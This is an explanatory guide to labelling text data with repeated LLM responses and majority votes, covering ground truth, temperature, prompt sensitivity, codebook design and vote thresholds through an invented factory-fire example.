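# Labelling data with repeated LLM responses and a majority vote

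## The procedure and what it means to call its labels ground truth

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can label data. A researcher supplies a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and the model returns one of those answers. The answer can change from one request to the next, so many researchers ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer as the label. They use this procedure to classify events, fill database fields from documents, and build the sets of "correct" answers, usually called "ground truth", used to score other systems.

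Take a short news report, invented for this example:

> A fire broke out late on Tuesday at a furniture factory in the harbour district. Crews had it under control by 3 a.m. An ambulance took two night-shift workers to hospital, where doctors treated them for smoke inhalation. Both went home on Wednesday morning.

A researcher sends a model the same report and question five times, each time in a fresh session. The question is whether the report describes a factory fire that injured someone, and the five responses are yes, yes, no, yes and yes. Each usable response counts as one vote, while a response such as "it depends" would not count. Yes wins four to one and becomes the voted label. Its vote share, the fraction of usable responses that gave the winning label, is 4/5, or 0.8.

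An annotator is whoever or whatever assigns labels, such as a research assistant, a paid worker on a website or, as here, a model. Annotators work from a codebook, which contains written definitions of the labels and rules for when each one applies. A reference label is one that somebody treats as correct when scoring something else. A researcher might check the voted label on the fire report against a fire inspector's reference label, or might use the voted label as the reference label for testing a cheaper program.

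The cheaper program could use rule-based extraction, with fixed patterns or keyword lists. One possible rule returns yes if the text contains "fire" or "blaze", and also "factory" or "mill", and also "injured", "hurt" or "burned". It always returns no on the fire report, which contains none of the last three words. Adding "hospital" to the list fixes this case, but the rule would then wrongly return yes for a fire that harmed nobody at a factory beside a hospital. Anyone can replicate such a rule exactly, but Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) observe in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that it typically loses some of the concept the researcher wanted to measure.

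### Why the same request gets different answers

An LLM produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

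Suppose that "yes" has a probability of 80% on the fire report and "no" has 20%. On average, one draw in five will then be "no". A setting called temperature changes the odds of "yes". They stay at 4 to 1 at temperature 1, rise to 16 to 1 at 0.5, and fall to 2 to 1 at a temperature of 2. At 0 the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. Many current models also write out some reasoning before the answer, and the responses can diverge early in that reasoning. If one response includes a sentence about the workers going home the next morning, the model continues from that sentence and may well end with "no".

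Even at temperature 0, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that this happened roughly a quarter of the time with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with Meta's llama3.1-8b. These figures count changes of wording, so the labels themselves presumably changed less. The main cause seems to be varying server load, according to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines, which Simon Willison quotes. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with the load. A different batch size can slightly alter the rounding in the arithmetic, which can change the token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

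### Three things "ground truth" can mean

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it has been in use since the 1960s. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, cite a definition from that field: "information obtained by direct measurement at ground level", as opposed to interpretation of an image taken from far away. In machine learning, the term now covers almost any labels that a project treats as true. For text, it conflates at least three things: the event (whether a factory fire injured anyone), the content of the document (whether the text states that it did), and the judgment of competent readers (whether people who know the codebook would agree that the answer is yes).

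For the fire report as printed, all three answers may well be yes, but small changes can make them differ. Suppose the newspaper runs a correction on Friday saying that the two workers came from a bakery next door, where an oven had filled the kitchen with smoke, and that nobody at the factory was hurt. The voted label would still be right about the document but wrong about the event. Collecting more responses would not help, because the model receives only the original text.

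Without the words about smoke inhalation, the text would state only that an ambulance took two workers to hospital, not that anyone was injured. Most readers would infer an injury, so "yes" would match their judgment but would be wrong as a record of what the document states. The difference matters to someone filling in a field called "injuries reported", but probably not to someone screening the news for fires worth a phone call.

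Readers may also disagree. If two people go to hospital with smoke inhalation and are home by morning, one coder may count them as injured and another may not, though neither has misread the text. Until the codebook covers smoke inhalation, there is no shared judgment for the voted label to match. Nakamura and two colleagues independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, always choosing between two labels. Their average pairwise agreement ranged from 98.7% on negative campaigning to 53.3% on emotive rhetoric, where tossing coins would have given about 50%. When they wrote a clearer codebook for one of the studies, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The person who writes the codebook therefore partly decides which labels readers will agree are correct.

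Researchers often substitute one of these for another, usually because of cost. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert et al., 2013) points out that real ground truth for satellite images would typically require field surveys over large and remote areas, so people commonly assume that an annotator's opinion is close enough. *Discipline and Label* (2024) goes further and calls the ground truth of machine learning "essentially a construct of human consensus". That describes much text labelling fairly well, but it doesn't fit questions whose answers don't depend on consensus, such as how many people factory fires injured last year.

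The substitution can also become impossible to undo. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset with labels from a field guide. The dataset's makers put every species of "unknown edibility" into the poisonous class. This rule is sensible for someone picking mushrooms to eat, but some of those species may not be poisonous, and the dataset no longer shows which species they were.

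### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same label, and validity is how well the label captures what the researcher set out to measure. It's easy to mistake reliability for validity because repeated responses show only how reliable the labels are.

Suppose a model labels 100 reports of factory fires, five times each, for whether anyone was injured. The codebook counts smoke inhalation as an injury, and by that standard 30 of the fires injured someone. In 12 of those 30, smoke inhalation was the only injury. The model answers "no" every time on those 12 and gives the correct label every time on the other 88. Every vote share is 1.0 and a second run would reproduce every label, so reliability is perfect. But according to the labels, 18% of the fires injured someone, when the correct figure under the codebook is 30%. An error that the model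 tends to repeat on the same item is a systematic error, and more votes do not remove it.

Now take a less consistent model with no such blind spot, which has an 80% chance of labelling any given report correctly. If its errors are independent, the majority of five responses will be right on about 94 reports in 100, against 88 for the steady model, even though two of its responses to the same report agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for both right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both wrong). Real models behave less neatly, but their repeatability and accuracy also don't always change together. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found that higher temperatures generally made three models less repeatable without a matching fall in accuracy. One of them, DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking, did modestly better at temperature 1 than at 0.

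Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the distinction in a form that survey researchers have long used. An observed label is the true label plus an error, and the error has separate parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the annotator + situational noise

The sum of an item's difficulty, the labeller's tendencies and noise was meant to describe human annotators, for whom the noise might be tiredness or distraction. If it also holds for an LLM, only the noise varies across five responses to one report. The item's difficulty and the model's tendencies stay the same, so the vote share reflects neither.

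The wording of the request also stays constant. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) draws on recent criteria from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which separate reliability under identical conditions from sensitivity, meaning stability when the researcher switches to another equally defensible task design. An LLM can be reliable and still do badly on sensitivity. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for. GPT-4o mini's accuracy at temperature 0 ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across the prompts. A researcher who sent just one of these prompts five times would not have seen this variation.

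The same criteria also distinguish validity from performance, which is agreement with a benchmark. The "88 right" above is a performance figure, so it is informative about injuries only if the reference labels are.

### Where the procedure came from

Researchers used majority votes to label data before LLMs existed. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and collected ten labels for every item. In one task, the workers chose the sense of the word "president" in 177 passages. Their majority vote matched the experts' reference label in all but one passage, which began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". The experts had wrongly labelled this president as the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against that label.

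Those ten votes came from ten accounts, which presumably belonged mostly to different people with different habits and gaps in their knowledge. Five responses from one model are more like one person answering five times.

Voting over repeated responses from a single LLM goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who called it self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning, drew 40 such outputs per question and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. This is plausible for arithmetic, where many different wrong answers are possible. But a yes-or-no question, like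 the one about the fire, has only one wrong answer, so all the responses that get it wrong agree with each other.

Researchers began using LLMs as annotators at about the same time. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) was an early test. The best-known study, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), followed within months and used gpt-3.5-turbo to label 6,183 tweets and news articles. Judged against trained annotators' labels, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than Mechanical Turk workers, at less than a third of a cent per label. The researchers also collected repeated responses, but to measure agreement rather than to vote. Across all tasks, two responses to the same text agreed 91% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 0.2. The model matched the trained annotators much less often.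 Its accuracy at judging whether a text was relevant ranged from 59% to 83% across the four datasets.

Much of this is out of date, because single responses to many questions with known answers are now so accurate that a vote has little left to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of maths problems from 98% to 99.6% by drawing 15 responses, at about 15 times the cost. Loo chose problems that the model could nearly always solve, so voting may still help more when labelling with an unclear codebook.

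Agreement between responses has also become weaker evidence that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared otherwise identical models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra responses only strengthen the vote for it.

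Gilardi and colleagues treated the trained annotators as correct. Nakamura and colleagues, however, found that 12 of the 13 LLMs they tested, all but the oldest, agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. So when a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. Nakamura's coders had no training and did not discuss hard cases, though, and a well-trained team would probably be harder for the models to match.

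Some recent users of the procedure are careful about what they call its output. de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, take a majority vote across eleven different LLMs, describe the result as an approximation, and treat agreement only as a sign of relative confidence. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) draws three responses from each of three models for 1,126 items and presents them as a measure of how consistently the models apply its scheme, not how accurately. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which looks for distorted patterns of thinking in texts, uses a stricter threshold than a simple majority. It draws five responses per text, keeps a label only if at least four include it, and puts the remaining texts in special categories for ambiguous cases. The fire report's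 label, with four votes out of five, would just meet this threshold.

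## Defining the labels and drawing the responses

One of the five responses to the fire report was "no". This may have been chance, but it may also have happened because the question doesn't specify whether smoke inhalation counts as an injury. Collecting more responses only reduces the effect of chance, so the researcher should clarify the question first.

### Writing the codebook entry and the schema

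Suppose a project starts with the question "Were there casualties in the factory fire?" Careful readers could disagree about the answer for several reasons. "Casualties" can mean the dead, or the dead and the injured. Firefighters may or may not count, and a trip to hospital may or may not be enough. The question also leaves no good answer for a report that mentions only the damage to the building. A usable codebook entry settles these points in advance:

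> Does the report state that the fire physically injured at least one person? Each report gets one label, for the first factory fire it describes. Burns, smoke inhalation, and injuries to firefighters or people escaping count, however minor. Deaths (a separate field), distress without a physical injury, and injuries from an earlier fire mentioned as background do not count. Treatment for smoke inhalation is "yes", even if the person went home the same day. A trip to hospital with no stated injury is "cannot tell".

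The entry also needs more than two permitted values:

| Value | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | The report states an injury that counts | "Doctors treated two workers for smoke inhalation." |
| no | The report states that nobody was injured | "Everyone got out unhurt." |
| not stated | The report is silent about injuries | "The fire destroyed the paint shop." |
| cannot tell | The report raises the matter but leaves it open or contradicts itself | "An ambulance took two workers to hospital." |

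If the model could choose only "yes" or "no", it would probably label the last two reports "no", and a count of harmless fires would then include fires that may have caused harm. If a request fails or returns something unreadable, the researcher should record the failure separately instead of assigning one of the four values, and send the request again.

When a project fills several fields at once, the schema lists each field with its type and permitted values. A field for the number of people injured could hold 0 if the report rules out injuries, another whole number if the report gives one, or nothing if it gives no number. The schema can also include rules that link fields, such as requiring the number to be 0 when the injury field is "no", and a program can reject any response that breaks them. These checks miss silent errors, which are wrong values that look plausible, such as a 3 for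 a report of two injured workers.

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) gives a complete set of such rules for hospital discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a patient leaves. Many of the rules separate things that are easily confused. For example, low blood pressure alone does not count as shock, and living alone does not count as lacking social support. For active substance use, tobacco does not count, and a patient who has been sober for five years is labelled "no". Newly started drugs are counted by distinct medication rather than by prescription. The value is 0 if a clear medication list contains nothing new, but empty if the note has no such list.

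Label values that overlap are also worth avoiding. One of Murin's fields records the patient's condition at discharge as stable, improved, unchanged, deteriorated, expired or not documented, but a patient can be both stable and improved, or stable and unchanged. The answers from two prompts matched on only 70% to 84% of notes, depending on which prompts Murin compared. They matched on about 96% for a field on whether patients could look after themselves, which had the values independent, assisted, dependent and not documented.

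### What changes when the prompt or the model does

These figures come from a larger test of how much the labels depend on choices that researchers usually make once and don't revisit. Murin used notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from one American hospital. The schema had 17 flags, such as whether the patient lived alone or had an acute kidney injury, each marked "yes", "no" or "not documented". It also had 47 tags for the reason for admission. The model could give a patient several tags but had to name one as the main reason.

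Murin wrote three prompts for this schema. The first described the task in ordinary prose, the second told the model to find evidence before choosing a value, and the third was a questionnaire with 25 numbered questions. Two OpenAI models, gpt-5.4-nano and the larger gpt-5.4, labelled the same 1,500 notes with each prompt, at temperature 0 and with reasoning off. There were no human labels, so Murin could measure how stable the labels were but not how accurate.

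For the flags, the median kappa between prompts was 0.69 with the small model and 0.68 with the large one, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The larger model was therefore no more stable overall, but agreement on individual flags changed a lot. It rose by 0.42 for long-term cognitive impairment and fell by 0.40 for acute kidney injury.

Most of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented". When Murin merged these two labels after the fact, the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. In a larger set of 6,500 notes labelled by the small model, the merger cut disagreements by 69%, from 24,523 to 7,688. Only 2% of the original disagreements were between "yes" and "no". Murin points out that merging any two values will remove some disagreements, but kappa, which allows for chance agreement, also rose.

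This is probably because a "yes" usually rests on a phrase in the note, while absence is often only implied. If a note describes a routine recovery and a discharge home, a reader may conclude that the doctors ordered no home nursing, although the note never mentions nursing. All three prompts include a warning not to treat silence as a "no". The LLM must still judge whether a description of a routine recovery counts as silence, and small changes in the prompt seem to change that judgment.

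The prompts, as printed, also contain conflicting rules, although Murin describes them as expressing one identical schema. The first lists being uninsured as a sign of financial hardship, while the second forbids inferring hardship from insurance status. For a patient with temporary delirium and no record of dementia, the first requires "no" for cognitive impairment, but the second allows either "no" or "not documented". Some of the measured disagreement therefore comes from differences in the label definitions. Pasting the same definitions into every version of a prompt and varying only the text around them would avoid this.

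It still makes sense to collect "no" and "not stated" as separate values, because a researcher can merge them later but cannot split them again. The mushroom dataset lost its species of unknown edibility through such a merge. After collecting both values, the researcher can check how much merging raises the agreement, and merge them before the analysis if the rise is large. If the distinction matters, Murin suggests moving it to its own field. For the fires, one field would record whether the report addresses injuries, and another whether there were any.

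The main reason for admission, by contrast, depended more on the model than on the prompt. With the larger model, changing the prompt changed the main tag on about 12% of notes, while changing the model and keeping the prompt the same changed it on 46% to 48%. All three prompts contain the same 47 definitions and nearly the same advice on when to use "other", so the models differed mainly in how they chose between tags that could both fit. The smaller model put 44% of its tags in catch-all categories such as "other" or "other cardiac reason", compared with 26% for the larger model, which used more specific tags instead. For example, fractures made up 0.3% of the smaller model's tags and 2.9% of the larger model's.

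The contrast is weaker than it looks, though. A new prompt changed the small model's main tag on 26% to 32% of notes, so part of the gap between the models may come from the small model's own instability. Murin also doesn't compare two runs of the same prompt, which would have shown how much the tags change when the prompt and model stay the same. Even so, a researcher who switches models halfway through a dataset should expect the labels to change at that point, and should label a sample of items with both models before continuing.

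Part of Murin's procedure for revising the prompts is worth copying. It used 200 notes for early drafts, another 150 for revisions, and a final 150 only once, at the end, to check that the revisions held up on new notes. During the revisions, the questionnaire prompt gave clusters of answers that differed from those of the other two prompts. The larger model rewrote the questionnaire prompt twice, which cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. The final version includes a specific warning against answering "no" about complications or home nursing just because the discharge looks routine. The rule is sensible, but the rewriting only brought one prompt closer to the other two, so if they were wrong about a flag, the questionnaire may now be wrong about it too.

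### How temperature changes the vote

Once the question is settled, the researcher has to decide how much the responses should vary. Temperature is the usual control. The decoder divides every token's score by it before converting the scores into probabilities. When the only options are "yes" and "no", with scores *s*(yes) and *s*(no) and temperature *T*, the odds are:

odds of "yes" = e^((*s*(yes) − *s*(no)) / *T*)

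Suppose the scores are 2.00 and 0.61, a gap of 1.39. At temperature 1 this gives the odds of 4 to 1 from the earlier example, because e^1.39 is about 4. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 2.77, which squares the odds. Doubling the temperature halves the gap, and the odds fall to their square root. If the five responses are independent, the vote changes as follows:

| Temperature | Gap after division | Odds of "yes" | One response is "yes" | "Yes" wins a vote of five |
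|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 79% |

Dividing the scores by the temperature never changes which score is higher. If the model favours "yes" and the right answer is "no", a lower temperature only makes the wrong label more certain. Adding votes has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, since both push the result towards the label that the model already favours. For a model that answers immediately, without reasoning, a vote at temperature 1 uses many responses to get the label that a single response at temperature 0 would give, although it also produces a vote share.

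This equivalence can fail when the model reasons before answering, because the most likely line of reasoning doesn't have to lead to the most likely answer. Suppose that at temperature 1, the model's reasoning about the fire report has a 40% chance of starting with the workers going home, after which it answers "no". It has a 35% chance of starting with the ambulance and a 25% chance of starting with the smoke, and in both cases it then answers "yes". So 60% of responses are "yes", and "yes" wins 68% of votes of five. At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the most likely opening, so the label is always "no".

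Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, compared the two approaches on the task of deciding whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article. Three models with downloadable weights labelled each summary three times with sampling on and once with sampling off. The scores below are balanced accuracy against human labels, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%.

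| Model | One response, average of three runs | Vote of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points better than a single response for all three models. For DeepSeek and Qwen, it also beat the best of the three runs. The gain for Llama is less convincing because its single runs differed by about as much. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance, but the losses against an average single response were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is within or close to the ordinary variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that switching sampling off made the labels repeatable without making them more accurate, while voting improved them slightly but required three times as many responses. All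 three models are now old, and voting would probably correct fewer errors with a stronger one.

### When temperature 0 still varies, or isn't available

Setting the temperature to 0 may not produce repeatable labels through an API (the interface a program uses to send requests to a provider's model), because the rounding varies with the server's load. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

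The provider's software groups the model's additions differently depending on how many requests it processes together, so the same prompt can produce different responses. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites evidence that this variation affects the final answers as well as their wording. Labels are most likely to change on items where two labels are almost equally likely, and on items where an early change in the response leads to different reasoning.

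Many APIs accept a seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a seed controls the random draw but not the differences in rounding. Software can remove those differences by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such software and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, though the first version was much slower, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machines can use this approach, but a customer of a commercial API depends on the provider to offer it.

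Many reasoning models don't let the researcher choose the temperature. OpenAI's API returns an error for GPT-5 if the temperature is anything but 1, as users report in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0 or no setting, and its reasoning is always on, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting for Claude 5 Sonnet without returning an error, as its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains. A researcher who missed this could report that labels were drawn at temperature 0 when they were drawn at the default.

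Responses can also barely vary at a temperature above 0. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had models answer questions by searching through documents, and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took identical steps in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7. The responses began to vary only after Mehta also set top_p, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens, to 0.95. Llama 3.1 70B, however, took an average of 2.3 different sequences of steps per question over five runs at temperature 0. Mehta's results for GPT-5 barely differ between temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, but OpenAI's own API rejects those settings, so they may have had no effect.

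The settings are worth testing before labelling the whole dataset. The researcher can pick ten items that look like close calls and send each one ten times. If the responses never vary when they should, the provider may be ignoring a setting, or the researcher's own software may be saving the first answer and reusing it.

When the temperature cannot be changed, the simplest option is to use the default, which normally gives the random variation that a vote needs. Collecting more responses per item will then make the voted label more repeatable, as a lower temperature would have done. Another option is to turn off reasoning, if the model allows it, since this may make the temperature adjustable. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists gpt-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". Turning off reasoning may reduce accuracy on difficult items,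 so the researcher should compare the two modes on items with known answers. Reasoning effort affects how long the model works on a question, so changing it is not a substitute for changing the temperature. The researcher should keep the effort level the same throughout a run.

### What to vary between responses

The researcher can send the same request each time, or vary the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. Each change can expose a different kind of error.

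| What varies | What disagreement can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw only | Items on which the model is close to undecided | Errors due to the wording, the option order or the model |
| The wording as well | Labels that depend on how someone phrased the question | Errors that the model makes under every wording |
| The order of the options as well | A preference for options in a certain position, such as the first | Errors that the model makes in every order |

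Varying the order of the options between requests makes a model's preference for the first option show up as disagreement, and the vote can then partly cancel it. If "yes" always comes first, a model with that preference will lean towards "yes" in all five responses, and the vote share will be misleadingly high. Reversing a scale, such as one from "very minor" to "very severe", is better than shuffling it, because a shuffled scale is confusing. Voting across different models can expose further errors, since models have different biases.

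The clearest evidence on wording comes from Liu, who wrote ten formal and ten conversational prompts for sorting 500 questions into six classes: number, location, person, description, entity and abbreviation. GPT-4o mini's accuracy varied by 26 percentage points across the prompts, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B varied by 36, from 39.2% to 75.6%. Style explained little of this variation. For GPT-4o mini, the formal prompts averaged 73.7% and the conversational ones 69.9%, but the formal prompts alone ranged from 62.8% to 80.8%. The best and worst prompts sound equally clear. Liu began the best with an instruction to examine the meaning of the question, and in the worst asked what kind of answer someone posing the question would expect.

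Liu then took majority votes across different prompts. GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts about 71% of the time, on average. The voted labels from two sets of five prompts agreed nearly 90% of the time, and those from two sets of ten about 95%. Part of this rise may be an artefact of having only 20 prompts. Two sets of ten chosen at random would share five prompts on average, which makes their votes more alike. But most of the improvement came with the first few prompts, where the overlap would be small. Liu also reports that accuracy rose by about 9% with ten prompts instead of one.

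Both models date from 2024 and were already old when Liu published the results in April 2026. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording; the larger of Murin's two models was less sensitive than the smaller one on the main reason for admission. The exact ranges are therefore a poor guide to a current model, but repeating the test takes little work.

A second task in the same paper, rating 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness, is harder to interpret. Liu describes these labels as much more stable and attributes this to the model's factual knowledge. That description holds when near misses earn partial credit, but when only exact matches count, pairs of prompts agreed on just 46% to 71% of the statements. Liu argues that the labels are stable even by this measure because the agreement rate varied little between pairs, but a consistent rate can still be low.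 Accuracy was only about 30%.

When everything varies at once, researchers can't tell why the responses disagree. A small pilot can separate the causes. For example, a researcher could take 100 items and five wordings, and send each wording twice for each item. If the two responses to the same wording agree on 95% of items, while responses to different wordings agree on only 80%, most of the disagreement comes from the wording. Items whose label changes with the wording are worth checking, because they often point to a missing rule in the codebook. If the two rates are about the same, repeated draws with a single wording are probably enough. The same design works for the order of the options.

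### Sending the requests

Each response should come from a separate request with no history. If the researcher asks again in the same conversation, the model also receives its earlier answer, and may repeat it or change it because the repeated question looks like a challenge. Asking for five answers in one request has the same problem. So does putting 20 reports in one request to save money, since the label for one report can affect the next. If cost makes such batches unavoidable, the researcher should at least shuffle the reports between responses, so that the same neighbours don't influence every vote. Some providers store part of a prompt to process it faster the next time, which should be harmless because, as Mehta notes, it normally affects speed and not the answers.

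If the model is to reason, the reasoning has to come before the label. A model writes its response in order, so an explanation that follows the label cannot influence it and may merely justify it. In a structured response, the evidence field should come before the label field. Murin's second prompt requires the model to find evidence before choosing each value, but it also forbids any text outside the structured response, and the model's reasoning mode was off. Unless the evidence field came first in that response, the model had nowhere to write down the evidence before choosing.

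Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried prompts that asked the models to reason step by step and prompts that included worked examples, but found that neither improved consistency or agreement with people. Asking for a short quotation from the text may still be worthwhile, because a person who checks the label later can see what it is based on.

The number of responses needed depends on how close the items are, meaning how evenly responses split between labels. If each response to an item independently has an 80% chance of being "yes", the majority is "yes" in 90% of votes with three responses, 94% with five and 97% with seven. If the chance is 55%, the majority is "yes" in 59% of votes with five responses and about 69% with 25. Adding responses therefore settles a close item slowly, and such an item more often needs a new rule in the codebook or a person to look at it. An odd number of responses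 prevents ties between two labels, but not among three or more.

Real gains are smaller than such calculations might suggest, because models repeat many of their errors. In Mehta's question-answering test, majority votes over three, five and ten responses raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 73.6% to 75.6%, 76.9% and 78.0% respectively. GPT-5 gained less than one percentage point from ten responses, and Gemini 3 Pro gained nothing. Three to five responses seem a reasonable start for most labelling, with more added only if a pilot shows that they improve the labels.

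The researcher can save money by stopping once the vote is settled. In a planned vote of five, three matching responses decide the result, since the other two cannot overturn it. This takes 3.6 responses on average if each has an 80% chance of being "yes", and about 3.1 if the chance is 98%. Waiting for each response before sending the next request is slow, so it is often easier to send three at once and request two more only if the first three disagree. That takes about 4.0 responses on average in the 80% case. Unusable responses don't count towards the three.

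A looser rule uses fewer responses but changes some labels. If the researcher stops when the first two responses match, and otherwise continues towards a vote of five, the average falls to 2.7 responses in the same example. "Yes" then wins 93% of the time instead of 94%. This may be worthwhile for a large dataset of mostly easy items.

Stopping early also distorts the vote share. If sampling stops after three matching responses, the item has a vote share of 1.0, but in the 80% example there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two missing responses would have differed. A researcher who plans to use vote shares to find doubtful items should either collect all five responses for every item or record the number of responses with each share, so that three out of three can be told apart from five out of five.

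## Combining responses into one label or record

With the responses collected, a program has to turn them into one label per item, or into one record if the schema has several fields. Details of that program can change the result even when the responses stay the same. Suppose the researcher asks whether the fire report states an injury and how many people the fire injured, and plans five votes. The responses should arrive in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

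| Response | Fault | Vote on injury |
|---|---|---|
| injury: yes; injured: 2 | None | yes |
| injury: Yes; injured: two | Capital letter, number written as a word | yes, after conversion |
| injury: yes; injured: 2 | Stray comma makes the JSON invalid | yes, after repair |
| injury: cannot tell; injured: empty | None | cannot tell |
| A sentence declining to discuss injuries | Refusal | No vote |

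A strict program would reject both the response with "Yes" and "two" and the one with the stray comma, leaving a tie between one "yes" and one "cannot tell". A program that accepts both would count three votes for "yes" and one for "cannot tell", then resend the refused request.

### From raw responses to a stored label

The program should take the same steps in the same order for every item:

1. Parse each response into fields, repairing faults that cannot affect the meaning, such as a stray comma.
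2. Check the fields against the schema. A response that lacks a required field casts no vote on that field.
3. Normalise equivalent values, so that "Yes" becomes "yes" and "two" becomes 2. A value that still matches nothing in the schema is unusable.
4. Count the votes for each value.
5. Apply the decision rule, which the researcher should fix in advance.
6. Store the label with the votes for every value, the number of responses planned, and the number that failed and why.

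If the repeated request returns "yes", the program stores "yes" with four votes, "cannot tell" with one, and a note of the refusal. The researcher can then use the stored counts to try a different rule later without sending new requests.

Repairing unmatched responses can matter more than the choice of rule for combining them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge whether feedback on faulty student programs was valid. About 9.7% of the judgments were missing, often because a model had misquoted the feedback or given the wrong line number, so the software could not match the judgment to the feedback. The researchers then mapped variants such as "incorrect" to "invalid" and accepted near matches of the text, which cut the missing share to 3.5%. They used the votes to estimate what fraction of each feedback-writing model's output was valid. The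 largest error of a simple majority vote fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points after the repairs.

Models sometimes return labels that have no obvious equivalent in the schema. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, GPT-4 returned 207 labels from outside the permitted list in one configuration, including "Paranoia" and "Procrastination". The researchers grouped these as "Others" and ignored them whenever the same response also contained a permitted label. This is safer than guessing which permitted label to substitute, but if the same unlisted label keeps appearing, the codebook may lack a category.

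### How many votes a label needs

Under a plurality rule, the label with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half of them. A strict majority requires more than half, and a supermajority requires some higher share, such as four votes in five. If two of five responses are "yes" and the other three are "no", "not stated" and "cannot tell", "yes" wins by plurality but has no majority. With only two labels and an odd number of usable votes, plurality and strict majority give the same result.

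Ties need their own rule. de-Marcos and colleagues choose the tied label that comes first alphabetically, which is easy to reproduce but not neutral. For the fire question, this rule would always choose "cannot tell" when it is tied and never choose "yes", so it would slightly undercount harmful fires. A random choice with a recorded seed avoids this bias. Requesting another response may also break the tie, but for such a close item it is often better to store "tied" and let a person decide.

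Raising the threshold for "yes" produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 reports state an injury. The model answers "yes" 80% of the time on those and 10% of the time on the other 700, and its errors are independent. With five responses per report, the researcher can expect roughly these errors:

| "Yes" votes required | Injury reports missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
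| 1 | 0 | 287 |
| 2 | 2 | 57 |
| 3 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 79 | 0 |
| 5 | 202 | 0 |

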